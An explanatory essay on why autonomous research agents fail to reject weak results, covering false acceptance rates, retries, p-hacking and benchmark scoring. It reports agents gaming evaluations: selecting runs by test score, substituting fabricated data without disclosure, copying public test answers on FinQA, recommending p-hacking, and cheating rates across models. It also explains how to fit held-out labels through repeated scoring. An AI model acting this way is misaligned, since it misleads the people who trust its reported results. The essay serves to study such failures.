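# Validation as the bottleneck for autonomous research agents: why running experiments does not ensure that weak results are rejected

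## What research agents do and what rejecting a result means

A research agent is a language model that chooses research steps and carries them out with tools, without a human directing each one. The tools usually include a literature search, a code editor and a computer to run code on. Software called the harness passes files and results to the model and starts the next step. Some agents cover a single stage of a project, while others, often called "AI scientists", go from a research question to a finished manuscript.

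Machines that test hypotheses are older than language models. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) traces them to the Robot Scientist programme in yeast genetics. The programme's machine, Adam, had made autonomous discoveries by 2009 and logged its hypotheses in a form others could audit. The AI Scientist, a 2024 system, combined idea generation, coding, experiments and drafting in one program built on language models. By 2025, workshops at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, had accepted papers written by such systems. Ding and colleagues write that, with the general toolkit behind the newer agents, the capability transferred but the verification did not.

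A completed run shows that a procedure finished, but not that the claim in the manuscript is true. Testing that claim requires validation, meaning the checks used to decide whether to keep, revise or reject an output as a scientific claim.

### One study, start to finish

The survey *AutoResearch AI* (2026) divides an agent's work into five stages: grounding in the literature, forming a hypothesis and a plan, experimenting, validating, and reporting. In an invented study that illustrates these stages, a company asks an agent to improve a classifier that marks customer messages as urgent or not urgent. The company gives the agent 20,000 labelled messages from about 3,000 customers.

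The agent reads forty papers and finds several that report gains from giving extra weight to the training examples a model gets wrong. It misses a paper in which the gain vanished once the researchers tuned the ordinary method properly. It hypothesizes that extra weight on hard messages will raise accuracy on messages the classifier has not seen. As a baseline, it plans to use the same classifier without the weighting, left on its default settings.

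Next the agent writes the training script, which randomly assigns 80 percent of the messages to training and 20 percent to the test. With six or seven messages per customer, most customers in the test portion also appear in the training portion, so the classifier can do well partly by recognising people, which won't help with new customers. The split inflates both scores, and it may well inflate the weighted version's more, since extra weight on hard examples encourages memorisation.

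The agent trains the baseline once. It tries several settings for the weighted version, picks one, trains it from twenty different random starting points and keeps the run with the best test score. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points, the best of twenty will be, on average, about 1.5 points above their mean, even if the method is no better. The baseline scored 88.1 percent and the best weighted run 90.3. Choosing the luckiest run accounts for most of that 2.2-point gain, and the rest could come from tuning, which the baseline never got.

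To validate the result, the agent reruns the winning script from the same starting point and gets 90.3 again. A second model reviews the draft and asks for a clearer figure. The manuscript then goes out with a claimed improvement of 2.2 points. Every number in it matches a log, and no program crashed.

### The same faults in real systems

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), an account of four attempts at autonomous research, describes a system whose baseline performed 95 percent below established benchmarks. The system went on to test its hypothesis anyway, although any comparison with such a baseline is meaningless.

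*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for faults of this sort under controlled conditions. The systems had to sort strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, an artificial task that could not have appeared in any model's training data.

Machine-learning researchers normally choose among versions of a model by their scores on training data and on a held-back "validation set", and they use the test set only once, at the end. To test whether agents instead pick lucky runs by their test scores, Luo and colleagues collected sets of five candidate experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then inverted only the test scores, so that the worst candidate appeared to be the best on the test set. An agent that ignored test results would have made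 the same choices as before. Over 200 trials, The AI Scientist v2 chose the candidate with the worst training and validation scores 49 percent of the time, up from zero before the inversion. For Agent Laboratory, the figure rose from 1 to 10 percent.

To check for leaks of test data, the researchers flipped 20 or 30 percent of the test labels, which should limit a classifier that has not seen those labels to roughly 80 or 70 percent accuracy. Neither Agent Laboratory nor The AI Scientist v2 trained on the test set. But in four of twenty runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported between 97 and 100 percent accuracy because it had replaced the supplied data with a subsample or with data it had made up, and its papers did not always mention the replacement. Both systems also chose benchmarks poorly. When the prompt listed the best known score beside each of twenty datasets, The AI Scientist v2 drew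 47 percent of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty tiers, compared with 18 percent when the scores were left out. Agent Laboratory mostly chose the first four datasets on the list, whatever they were.

These results come from two systems on one toy task, running on models that are now old. Newer models may well choose datasets more sensibly, but I doubt they will fix the selection fault as easily, because the harness gives the component that picks the winner access to the test scores.

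### Validation as rejection

Both systems are built to score candidates and carry the best one forward, which can mean reporting a lucky result even though nobody intended that. *AutoResearch AI* presents validation "less as a scoring problem than as a rejection problem", and its argument applies here because one output always has the highest score, even when all of them are worthless. In the invented study, scoring picks out the best of twenty runs, whereas rejection would require checking whether any of them justifies the claim and being able to conclude that none does.

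According to the survey, running experiments "does not by itself imply the presence of meaningful rejection pressure". Running code does expose some problems, since a broken script crashes and a bad hypothesis can produce a bad result. The weighted classifier, for example, might have scored 85 percent. The survey treats contact with a working environment as the point where claims can first be contradicted. But an agent that sees 85 can change a setting and try again until it gets 90.3. Some other part of the workflow has to make the agent take the contrary evidence into account.

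*AutoResearch AI* sorts the ways of doing this into three kinds, according to where the pressure comes from.

Reruns are the checks closest to the experiment. They include repeating a run, comparing it with baselines, and removing one component to see whether the gain disappears. Rerunning both classifiers from twenty fresh starts would have exposed the lucky draw but not the faulty split, which every rerun would have used. Reruns can therefore confirm the wrong thing, according to the survey. Automated loops rely heavily on them. Ding and colleagues classed nine systems as closing the loop from result to next experiment, and seven of those did so by mechanical reruns. For the eighth, the only evidence of its checks was its developers' own account. The ninth, the only one with outside validation inside the loop, predates language-model agents.

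In critique, a human or machine reader raises objections that the agent must answer. A good critic would have asked for a tuned baseline, but could easily miss the problem with the split if the only detail in the manuscript is that the agent held out 20 percent of the messages. Machine critics may also learn the style of a review without the judgment.

Expert or delayed evaluation relies on specialists or on evidence that arrives later. For example, the company finds that its classifier is less accurate on customers who joined after the study. Of the three, this is the closest to how scientists ordinarily decide which claims to accept. It is also slow and expensive, which the survey gives as a reason validation holds back autonomous research.

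The tests a result must pass also depend on which of its qualities is being judged. The survey lists five, and the invented study fares differently on each.

| Quality | What it asks | The urgent-message study |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Does the work go beyond recombining what is known? | Barely: the method came from the papers the agent read |
| Validity | Do the question, method, execution and conclusion hold together? | No: the split, the baseline and the choice of run all undercut the conclusion |
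| Impact | Does the result matter to later work? | Unknown until someone uses it |
| Reliability | Does it hold up under reruns and changed conditions? | From the same starting point yes, from new ones probably not |
| Provenance | Can a reader trace the claim to its data, code and decisions? | Only if the agent kept all twenty runs |

A result that looks strong in one row can wrongly get credit for the others, a mistake the survey calls "authority borrowing". This undeserved credit usually comes from released code. Ding and colleagues found that 83 percent of 24 research systems had published their code, while 38 percent had published the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

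The emphasis on rejection also explains how *AutoResearch AI* grades workflows. Its scale runs from L0, where humans do everything, to L4, where AI completes research without routine human involvement. Systems that run from idea to manuscript still get only L2, "human-verified, AI-executed", because covering more stages does not raise the grade while people still have to decide which results to reject.

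### A working definition

The survey emphasizes "rejection pressure" but does not formally define it. A usable definition is how strongly a workflow filters out weak results. To do this, the workflow needs checks that sound claims pass more often than unsound ones. A failed check must also change what the agent does next, whether it drops the claim, narrows it or redesigns the experiment.

A workflow can have either part without the other. Almost any threshold would have caught the baseline that fell 95 percent short, yet the system carried on to its comparison. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a milder case, in which agents handled the engineering well but could not back out of failing approaches, even after negative feedback from AI reviewers.

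The selector in The AI Scientist v2 has the opposite problem. It decides which experiment goes forward, but it bases that choice on the wrong evidence. In the invented study, picking one of the twenty runs at random would have been better than picking the winner, because a random run gives an unbiased estimate of how the method scores on that test set. The rerun from the same starting point also fails to discriminate, because a deterministic script will pass it whether the script's claim is true or false.

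Many harnesses respond to a failed check by sending the agent back for another attempt. This changes what the agent does next, but it isn't enough to count as rejecting a result. If the agent retries until an attempt passes and the manuscript doesn't report the number of attempts, the check merely selects a favorable result from many tries. A failed check has to affect the claim itself, for instance by lowering the confidence with which the paper states it.

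### What the cited works support

*AutoResearch AI* cites three works for its claim that validation is a central bottleneck and that running experiments does not guarantee that weak results are rejected. The broadest is a survey by Xie, Weng and colleagues, *How Far Are AI Scientists from Changing the World?* (2025). It describes four levels of capability: acquiring knowledge, generating ideas, "verification and falsification", and improving through feedback. The survey finds that systems are increasingly good at proposing hypotheses but poor at testing them. It attributes this to both the underlying models and weak research skills, including the use of incorrect validation methods.

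Their third level is wider than validation, however, because it includes designing and running the experiment as well as judging the outcome, and much of their evidence is about running it. For example, they cite a best score of 39 percent on a benchmark for turning descriptions of algorithms into working code. That figure dates from early 2025 and is weak evidence about present models. Even at face value, it partly weakens the later survey's use of it, since an agent that cannot build the experiment lacks more than the ability to reject weak results.

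Xie and colleagues also had an AI reviewer, DeepReviewer-14B, grade 28 public papers from five AI scientist systems. The best system averaged 4.63 out of 10, and the reviewer found "experimental weakness" in every paper. I put little weight on that last result, because a defect found in all 28 papers doesn't help distinguish between them, and the tally of defects includes no human-written papers for comparison. Their warning about "looping errors" is more relevant. An agent that relies only on its own feedback can amplify a mistake from one round to the next because its self-check fails to distinguish good results from bad ones, though they don't report how often this happens. Overall, their survey supports the claim by implication.

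*AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) compares agents' results on 20 machine-learning tasks with published ones, but it does not measure what the agents discarded. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct support for treating validation as the bottleneck. It reports that reliable ways to verify agents' discoveries are still lacking, and it traces most failures to planning and drawing conclusions rather than to writing or running code. However, it grades agents' final conclusions, so it does not count the unsound results that a check inside the workflow stopped or let through.

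## How much a passed check tells us

The value of a passed check depends on two rates. Let *a* be the share of sound claims that pass and *b* the share of unsound claims that pass. Then b is the false acceptance rate and 1 − a is the false rejection rate. If a share *p* of the claims was sound before anyone checked, p·a of all the claims are sound and pass, while (1 − p)·b are unsound and pass. The share of accepted claims that are sound is therefore

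p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

Suppose a group of agents produces 1,000 claims, of which 100 are sound. One check is whether the code ran to the end. Code for a bad idea often runs, so suppose 95 percent of the sound claims and 90 percent of the unsound ones pass. That leaves 95 sound and 810 unsound claims, which raises the sound share from 10 percent to only 10.5 percent. A harder check compares each method with a well-tuned baseline on fresh data. If 80 percent of the 100 sound claims and 5 percent of the 900 unsound ones pass this check, 80 sound and 45 unsound claims remain, and the sound share is 64 percent.

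When a equals b, both cancel out of the formula and leave p, so a pass gives no information about whether a claim is good. This is why running an experiment does not ensure that weak results are rejected. The code-ran check rejected 95 claims, but good and bad claims made up nearly the same proportions of those as of the original set. Tossing a coin would reject about 500 claims and leave the mix of good and bad claims unchanged.

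*The Clinical Interpretation of Research* (Pauker, 2005) gives a simpler version that multiplies the odds before the check by a/b to get the odds after it. The odds here start at 1 to 9. Passing the code-ran check multiplies them by 1.06, and passing the fresh-data check multiplies them by 16.

*OmniScientist* (2026) describes a research agent whose harness requires, among other conditions, that at least one script finish without an error and produce real output. Over 36 runs, two thirds of all rejections concerned the selection of results. Typically, the agent had run many analyses and the draft presented a non-significant result as a finding. The code had run in those cases, so an execution check alone would not have rejected the drafts.

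### Tests that a false claim would fail

The idea that support requires a risk of failure is much older than research agents. In *Science*, a lecture on how science differs from pseudo-science, the philosopher Karl Popper (1957) recalled describing a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler in 1919. Adler, who had not seen the child, immediately explained the case by his theory of inferiority feelings. Popper came to think that the theory could explain any behaviour, including that of a man who drowns a child and that of a man who dies trying to save one. In the terms used here, a and b were both 1. Einstein's theory of gravitation predicted that the sun would visibly shift the positions of nearby stars during an eclipse, and observers might have found no shift. Popper concluded that confirmations should count only when they come from such risky predictions.

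In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo (2022) makes this a requirement on methods. Data support a claim only if they agree with it and the claim would probably not have passed so well if it were false. Mayo (2024) defines a test's severity as the probability that it would have exposed a flaw in the claim. By this standard, working code gives a claim almost no support, because unsound claims fail the check that the code ran only 10 percent of the time.

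Severity is close to 1 − b, but severity concerns one claim and the ways it could be wrong, while b is an average over all the unsound claims that reach a check. The fresh-data check might catch 95 percent of unsound claims and still always miss a particular fault.

Mayo also judges the inquiry rather than the theory, because researchers can protect a perfectly falsifiable claim by the way they handle the data. Her example is a set of cancer trials at Duke University from 2007 to 2010. Over 100 patients signed up for the trials, which relied on a model that supposedly predicted which chemotherapy would work for each patient. The model's developers reported testing it on held-out samples, but a student objected that they had removed over half of the original samples and kept only those that fit the model best. With samples chosen that way, the check could hardly have failed. When Baggerly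 and Coombes, at another cancer centre, kept the training and test samples apart, the predictions were no better than chance.

### Base rates and bias

Popper thought scientists look for bold theories and try hard to refute them. He had little interest in how probable a theory was, so he would not have wanted the number the formula gives. The formula draws more on medical screening, where a positive test for a rare disease is often wrong.

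*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) applies the same reasoning to published research. Its "positive predictive value" is the share of accepted claims that are sound. Here a is a study's statistical power (its chance of detecting a real effect), b is the significance threshold, usually 0.05, and R is the odds that a tested relationship is real. A positive finding is more likely true than false only if power times R exceeds the significance threshold.

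In Ioannidis's example, researchers test 100,000 gene variants for a link with schizophrenia, and ten of the links are real. With 60 percent power, a result that just reaches significance has only a 12 in 10,000 chance of being true, up from 1 in 10,000 before the study.

Ioannidis adds a bias term, u, for the share of analyses that should have been negative but that researchers present as positive. They might drop some patients or redefine the disease after seeing the data. A u of 10 percent cuts the chance in the gene example to 4.4 in 10,000. In the example of 1,000 claims, the same bias would raise the pass rate of unsound claims from 5 to 14.5 percent and lower the sound share of passing claims from 64 to 39 percent.

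### Trying until something passes

A small false acceptance rate also grows quickly if the agent can retry. Suppose it can repeat the fresh-data check up to twenty times, with new data each time, and one pass is enough. Retrying cannot make an unsound claim true, but it raises the claim's chance of passing from 5 percent to 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. Nearly every sound claim passes too, but this helps little because most of them passed the first time.

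| Tries allowed | Sound claims accepted (of 100) | Unsound claims accepted (of 900) | Sound share of accepted claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 2 | 96 | 88 | 52% |
| 5 | 100 | 204 | 33% |
| 10 | 100 | 361 | 22% |
| 20 | 100 | 577 | 15% |
| 100 | 100 | 895 | 10% |

As the number of tries grows, both pass rates approach 1 and the share of passing results that are sound returns to p. The fresh-data check then becomes as uninformative as the check that the code ran.

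Ioannidis derived the same result for several teams working on one question, when people pay attention to any team that finds something. For ten teams in the gene example, he prints a chance of 1.5 in 10,000, but his formula gives 2.5 in 10,000. A single agent can now run all ten teams' tests itself.

A reader can correct for repeated tries only if they know how many there were, so seeing only the successful one isn't enough. To hold the overall false acceptance rate at 5 percent over twenty independent tries, for example, each try has to meet a threshold of about 0.26 percent.

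Agents make such searches easy, and some suggest them. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes agents that help staff run A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to different users. In a number of sessions, the agent recommended p-hacking, which means manipulating an analysis until the result is statistically significant, for instance by removing data from unfavourable days. Some users asked for this themselves, such as by requesting any seven-day period with a significant result or a justification for dropping a particular date. The operators now audit completed sessions for such requests.

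Agents can produce results similar to p-hacked ones without being asked to p-hack. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave each agent one of two opposing beliefs about a disputed question, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. All the agents working on a question received the same data and an instruction to analyse it rigorously. Each fitted 100 statistical models in ten rounds and then chose one to report. A run took about fifteen minutes and cost $1.68. The two groups' results were nearly identical at first, diverged as the agents decided what to try next, and diverged further when they picked the final model. The groups still reached opposing conclusions after the researchers shuffled the data to remove any link between immigration and attitudes, though the gap was smaller.

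Preregistration, in which researchers commit to an analysis before seeing the results, is the traditional defence against p-hacking. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that this defence is weaker when a language model labels or generates the data, because researchers can run a released model at any time and try out analyses before preregistering one. The paper proposes preregistering the analysis for a model that does not exist yet.

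Miao and colleagues instead try to reconstruct the missing attempts. Their *m-value* is the probability that another acceptable analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. For the immigration question, they collected 4,392 analyses from agents for about $100. The middle 95 percent ranged from a strongly significant negative effect to a significant positive one. Of the statistically significant analyses that human researchers had published on the same question, 40 percent fell in the most extreme 5 percent of the agents' distribution, compared with 16.7 percent of the agents' own significant results. A low m-value suggests selective reporting, but a claim with a high m-value can still be false, because a defect in the data would affect all 4,392 analyses.

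### When each try is a new answer

Retrying makes more sense when each attempt produces a different answer, because a later one might be right. Programmers do this when they ask a model for new code until some version passes the tests. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied how much this method can help if the tests sometimes accept wrong code.

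Researchers used the original tests for two sets of programming tasks as the check, then ran a much larger set of hidden tests to see which of the accepted programs really worked. One faulty program was supposed to pick out the positive numbers in a list but turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

Weaker models produced more of these false passes. Even with unlimited tries, some of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a strong model, because too many of their passing programs were wrong. More tries produce more passing programs but do not make the tests better at detecting incorrect ones.

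The false acceptance rate also rose with the number of attempts, even though each attempt is independent of the last. Stroebl and colleagues' explanation is that models solve the easy tasks within a few attempts, so the tasks still open after several rejections are mostly hard ones, where wrong answers are common.

Their mathematical model uses values measured for a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B. In it, 58 percent of tasks are easy and 42 percent are hard. Llama solves 87 percent of the easy tasks and 13 percent of the hard ones, and the tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. A first program that passes is correct 84 percent of the time. One rejection raises the chance that the task is hard from 42 to 83 percent, so a second program that passes is correct only 58 percent of the time. A third program that passes is correct 42 percent of the time, so it is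 more likely wrong than right.

Resampling still raises the share of tasks with a correct final answer, from 56 percent for a single unchecked attempt towards a ceiling of about 72 percent. Whether this gain is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. When the harm from a false pass was four times the benefit of a correct program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models shown, even with free computing. When the harm was high enough, the best number of attempts was zero.

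The models are old and the tasks are short exercises, so the numbers won't carry over to current research agents. The ceiling still applies, because any check that sometimes accepts wrong answers has one.

### Checks that share errors

Requiring a claim to pass several checks has the opposite effect to allowing it several tries. If the 1,000 claims must pass two independent fresh-data checks, 64 sound claims and only about two unsound ones survive, so 97 percent of the surviving claims are sound. *Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) makes this case for replication. It cites a survey in which 166 reported links between genes and common diseases had been studied three or more times, and only six of them replicated consistently.

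The 97 percent assumes that the checks make their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that 18 of the 900 unsound claims share a fault that the check cannot detect, like the faulty split in the urgent-message study when the new messages come from the same customers. These 18 claims pass every time, while the other 27 that passed the first check did so by chance. A second check removes nearly all of those 27 but none of the 18, and it also rejects 16 sound claims, so the sound share rises only to 77 percent. A third check lowers the share to 74 percent, because it rejects more sound claims when almost none of the 27 are left to remove.

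Ioannidis (2007) gives the ceiling for this situation as 1 − u/(R + u). With R at 1/9 and u at 2 percent, the ceiling is 85 percent, even for checks with no random error. Exceeding it requires a different kind of check, such as having someone read the code that splits the data.

One benefit of shared errors is that they make retrying less harmful. If all twenty tries pass or fail together, an unsound claim gets one chance to pass instead of twenty, and the share of passing claims that are sound stays at 64 percent. Rerunning a deterministic script therefore neither helps nor hurts.

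A human reviewer and an AI reviewer can miss the same flaws. In the study by Miao and colleagues, most reports passed both an AI reviewer and a majority of human experts, all of whom saw a summary of the chosen analysis but none of the 99 others.

### If nobody knows p

The formula depends on p, which is usually a guess. Wren (2005), in *Truth, Probability, and Frameworks*, objected that Ioannidis relied on a probability nobody can know in advance, since the purpose of the research is to find it out. In a comment, Goodman and Greenland (2007) found his argument somewhat circular. In their view, his model weakens the evidence from any study so much that most findings are bound to look doubtful. They did agree that there are more false claims than many people suspect.

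Mayo and Morey (2017), in *A Poor Prognosis for the Diagnostic Screening Critique of Statistical Tests*, go further and reject the predictive value as a way to judge statistical tests. In a set of lecture slides, Mayo (2019) gives the example of Isaac, a student who passes a battery of tests for college readiness. Nearly every ready student passes, and so do 5 percent of the others. If Isaac comes from a town where one student in a thousand is ready, the predictive value of his passing, which is his chance of being ready, is about 2 percent. The same scores would give him a high chance if he came from a better-prepared suburb. Mayo objects that this judges Isaac by his neighbours, when the evidence that matters is how well he did on demanding tests.

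She has a point about a single claim that someone has examined closely. But she also calls the predictive value "fine for luggage", and an organisation with thousands of agent-written manuscripts is much like an airport with thousands of bags. It has to decide which manuscripts to examine closely, and it matters in practice how many of those it lets through are bad, as a share of the total let through.

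We can compare checks by a/b without knowing p, because their ranking is the same for any plausible value of p. If 1 percent of all results are sound, 14 percent of those that pass the fresh-data check are sound, and if 50 percent are sound, the figure rises to 94 percent. Checking only that the code ran barely changes the share in either case.

Soundness also comes in degrees. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* notes that Ioannidis's model treats each hypothesis as true or false, whereas an effect can be large, small or negligible. This changes b as well as p. In Mayo's slides, a test declares an effect when the measured average is at least two standard errors above zero (a standard error is the typical size of the chance variation in that average). If there is no effect, the result still passes about 2.5 percent of the time. If the researcher claims an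 effect of at least three standard errors and the real one is 2.9, the claim is false, but the result passes 82 percent of the time. A false acceptance rate therefore means little without an exact statement of the claim, including the size of the effect.

Even then, b can be hard to calculate. *The Combinatorics of Falsification and Hypothesis Testing* (2022) objects that Mayo's account gives no general way to compute the probability of a result if the hypothesis is false. A claim can be false in many ways, and each may lead to different data. A practical answer is to plant known faults in some manuscripts and count how many pass, but the resulting rate covers only those kinds of fault.

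### The cost of rejecting sound claims

The fresh-data check also rejects 20 of the 100 sound claims. Stroebl and colleagues consider such errors less serious than false passes, because one can generate more programs until a correct one passes. That works where correct answers are common and each attempt takes little effort, but a research group that wrongly drops a true finding may not return to it. Ioannidis calls a related problem "reverse bias", in which noisy measurements, poor use of data or conflicts of interest hide real effects. He thought it less common than ordinary bias but knew of no good large-scale evidence.

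Allowing a second try recovers 16 of the 20 lost sound claims but admits another 43 unsound ones. A stricter check rejects more of both. If the scores follow a bell curve, a threshold that only 1 percent of unsound claims pass would cut the pass rate of sound ones from 80 to about 56 percent. The sound share of accepted claims would rise to 86 percent, with 24 more sound claims and 36 more unsound ones rejected. The stricter check is worthwhile if accepting an unsound claim does more than about two thirds as much harm as accepting a sound one does good. It may not be worthwhile in early exploratory work, where a later experiment will catch most of the mistakes.

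More data can lower both error rates at once. With four times as many independent observations, the stricter threshold would still pass only 1 percent of unsound claims while passing more than 99 percent of sound ones. About 92 percent of the claims that pass would then be sound, provided the errors are random.

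## Scoring runs against a metric

The simplest way to check a research agent's work is to score it. The agent submits code or a file of predictions, and a program called a grader compares the predictions with correct answers that the agent never received. The score, such as the share of correct predictions, is then compared with a baseline or the best published result. Nobody has to read a manuscript, so a lab can run the check thousands of times.

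AIRS-Bench applies this check to machine-learning research. Lupidi and colleagues built about 100 tasks and kept 20, drawn from 17 papers. The tasks range from rating how similar two sentences are to predicting the properties of molecules. For each task, the agent gets a description, training data, test questions without answers and the grader's code. It gets no starter code and isn't told the method or score of the paper it has to beat. It has 24 hours on one GPU to train a model and submit predictions.

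Some tasks use measures that should be high, such as accuracy, and others use measures that should be low, such as forecasting error. To average them, the benchmark converts each raw score *s* into a normalised score:

(φ(s) − φ(s_worst)) / (φ(s_best) − φ(s_worst)), where φ(s) = −log₁₀ |s − s_perfect|

Here s_worst is the worst result any agent got on the task, s_best is the best published result and s_perfect is the ideal value, such as 100 percent accuracy or zero error. The worst result scores 0, and a result that matches the published best scores 1. Because of the logarithm, going from 99 to 99.9 percent accuracy counts as much as going from 90 to 99. A run without a valid submission also scores 0.

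One task, SICK, is to determine whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The best published accuracy is 90.5 percent. If the worst agent's accuracy were 50 percent, an agent with 81 percent accuracy, which makes twice as many errors as the published method, would get a score of 0.58. An agent with 93.1 percent would get 1.19. These scores depend on the worst agent's result. If another agent had an accuracy of 10 percent, the score of the agent with 81 percent would rise from 0.58 to 0.69 with no change in its accuracy. Average scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same worst results.

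Lupidi and colleagues ran each of 14 agents at least ten times on each of 20 tasks. Each agent paired a language model with a search method. The best agent's average score was 0.40, and the average across all 14 was 0.24. At least one run beat the best published result on only four of the tasks. About 45 percent of runs ended without a valid submission.

Those agents ran on older models such as GPT-4o and o3-mini. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari et al., 2026) reports an average of 0.684 with a newer open model, Qwen3.6-27B. The average rose to 0.729 when the agent proposed 15 candidate solutions at a time and ran small pilot experiments to choose one for a full run.

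### What scoring filters out

A method that does not improve the metric fails, however well the agent writes about it. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) tested agents on five papers that leading conferences had singled out in 2025, with 39 sub-tasks in total. The agent received each paper's data, grader and older comparison methods, but not the paper's own method. An agent running GPT-5 beat the strongest older method in one of 15 runs and completed 26.5 percent of the sub-tasks on average. The scores were enough to reject the other 14 runs, so no one had to judge the agent's arguments.

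Scoring also rejects good ideas that an agent carries out badly. In another experiment, Garikaparthi and colleagues told the agent the core idea of each withheld method, which the original papers had shown to work. The agent still fell short of the baselines. In the reinforcement-learning task, the idea was to train on extra, artificially generated experience, but the agent's generator never produced any. The run scored 71, against 4,102 in the original paper. Judging the idea by that score would have meant rejecting a method that works. Failures like this also suggest that validation is not the only bottleneck, although GPT-5 is more than a year old and current agents may do better.

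An agent can avoid some of these false rejections by looking into why a score fell. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose score dropped when it added a second training objective to a model predicting magnetic interactions between atoms. The agent read the logs and noticed that training had taken only 15 minutes of the nine hours available and that the model was still improving when it ended. It kept the idea, trained a larger model for longer and, after further changes, reached a gold-medal score on a task where no other reported agent had won any medal.

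### Where the higher scores came from

The four AIRS-Bench records are less impressive on inspection. In the rideshare forecasting task, the best published result came from a general-purpose model that had never been trained on that dataset. The agent trained a network on that data and cut the error from 1.185 to 1.153. On Winogrande, which tests working out what a pronoun refers to, the agent fine-tuned a newer pretrained model in the standard way. Each record is also the best of at least 140 runs, so some luck was probably involved.

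AIRA2, built by Hambardzumyan and colleagues, had far more computing power. It used eight GPUs for about 72 hours, with three runs per task, and beat the best published result on 11 of the 20 tasks. The researchers then read the code behind every solution and found that only six of the 11 wins were fair.

Four of the fair wins were predictions of molecular properties, where the agent cut the error by 8 to 29 percent. The others were rideshare forecasting and Winogrande, a pronoun task. The worst of the unfair wins was on FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports. The agent found the test answers in a public copy of the dataset and scored 100 percent, while the best published score was 78. On another pronoun task, it trained on the test examples, which were public under another name. For a programming task, it picked a pretrained model that had probably been trained on the problems.

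The last two cases, both based on SICK, are milder. The agent chose models that others had already trained on similar sentence comparisons. Hambardzumyan and colleagues flag this as an unfair advantage, but an engineer who wanted the best sentence classifier would do the same. The objection applies only if the score is meant to measure a new method. They also write that every language or code task the agent won raised some concern, although their list of fair wins includes Winogrande.

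Before the audit, the scores did not distinguish the two groups. The copied FinQA answers beat the published best for that task by 28 percent, and the best molecular result beat the published best for its task by 29 percent. Under the AIRS-Bench formula, the FinQA score is infinite because its distance from a perfect score is zero. If a win counts as sound only when the agent earned it fairly, six in eleven accepted claims were sound.

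How often a high score comes from cheating depends heavily on the model. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaging the share of cheating runs over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), the rate was 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

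Such differences affect how likely a winning run is to be honest. Suppose 5 percent of honest runs beat a published result, while every cheating run appears to. With a cheating rate of 0.8 percent, 86 percent of the winning runs would be honest. That share would fall to 37 percent at a cheating rate of 8 percent, and to 3 percent at 62.8 percent. These shares are only illustrative, because Gray Swan's scenarios are not research projects and not every attempt to cheat would succeed. But a lab that switches to a cheaper model and keeps the same grader may get a much higher false acceptance rate without noticing.

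### When an honest score supports the wrong claim

A score may be obtained fairly and still measure the wrong thing. If one in ten of the customer messages in the invented study were urgent, a program that labelled every message "not urgent" would be 90 percent accurate, nearly matching the agent's winning 90.3 percent, without finding a single urgent message. Comparing more classifiers by accuracy would not expose the problem, because accuracy is the wrong metric for this task.

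The choice matters in ResearchGym's one successful run too. The task was to explain the predictions of a time-series model, and the paper's main measure had two variants. The agent beat the baseline by 31 percent on one variant and fell 8 percent short on the other. The reported improvement of 11.5 percent is the average of the two. A manuscript that mentioned only the first variant would have reported a 31 percent improvement.

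A score can also reward correct predictions that rest on a wrong explanation. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replayed 31 archived runs in which agents experimented in simulated physics worlds and tried to work out the hidden laws. One agent had experimented only in conditions where the right law and a wrong one produce the same motion. It predicted every held-out trajectory to within the noise but named the wrong force law, so a grader that checked only predictions would have passed it.

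In the fair wins on molecular tasks, the agent lowered the error by combining several neural networks with physics-based features, but it is similarly unclear which component was responsible. The benchmark's grader receives only predictions, so the benchmark doesn't require the reruns that would settle this.

The grader also does not check whether a claim goes beyond the data tested. The molecules all come from QM9, a standard dataset of small organic molecules. The score supports a claim about similar molecules, but the agent would get the same score if it claimed better predictions for drugs or proteins in its paper.

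### Repeated use of held-out data

Held-out data makes a good test because nothing in the agent's method depends on it. That stops being true once the agent uses a score on that data to decide what to try next. Picking the best score from many independent tries already inflates a result, but an agent that combines what it learned from many scores can inflate it much more.

Suppose the 4,000 test labels in the urgent-message study were coin flips, so that no classifier could really do better than 50 percent. An agent submits 400 sets of random guesses and gets a score for each. The best set will score about 52.3 percent. If the agent then reverses the guesses in every set that scored below 50 percent and takes a majority vote of all 400 sets, the vote will score about 60 percent on this test set. With 4,000 sets, it would score about 79 percent. The agent can fit the test labels without seeing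 them because each score contains some information about them, but the vote would still score 50 percent on new messages.

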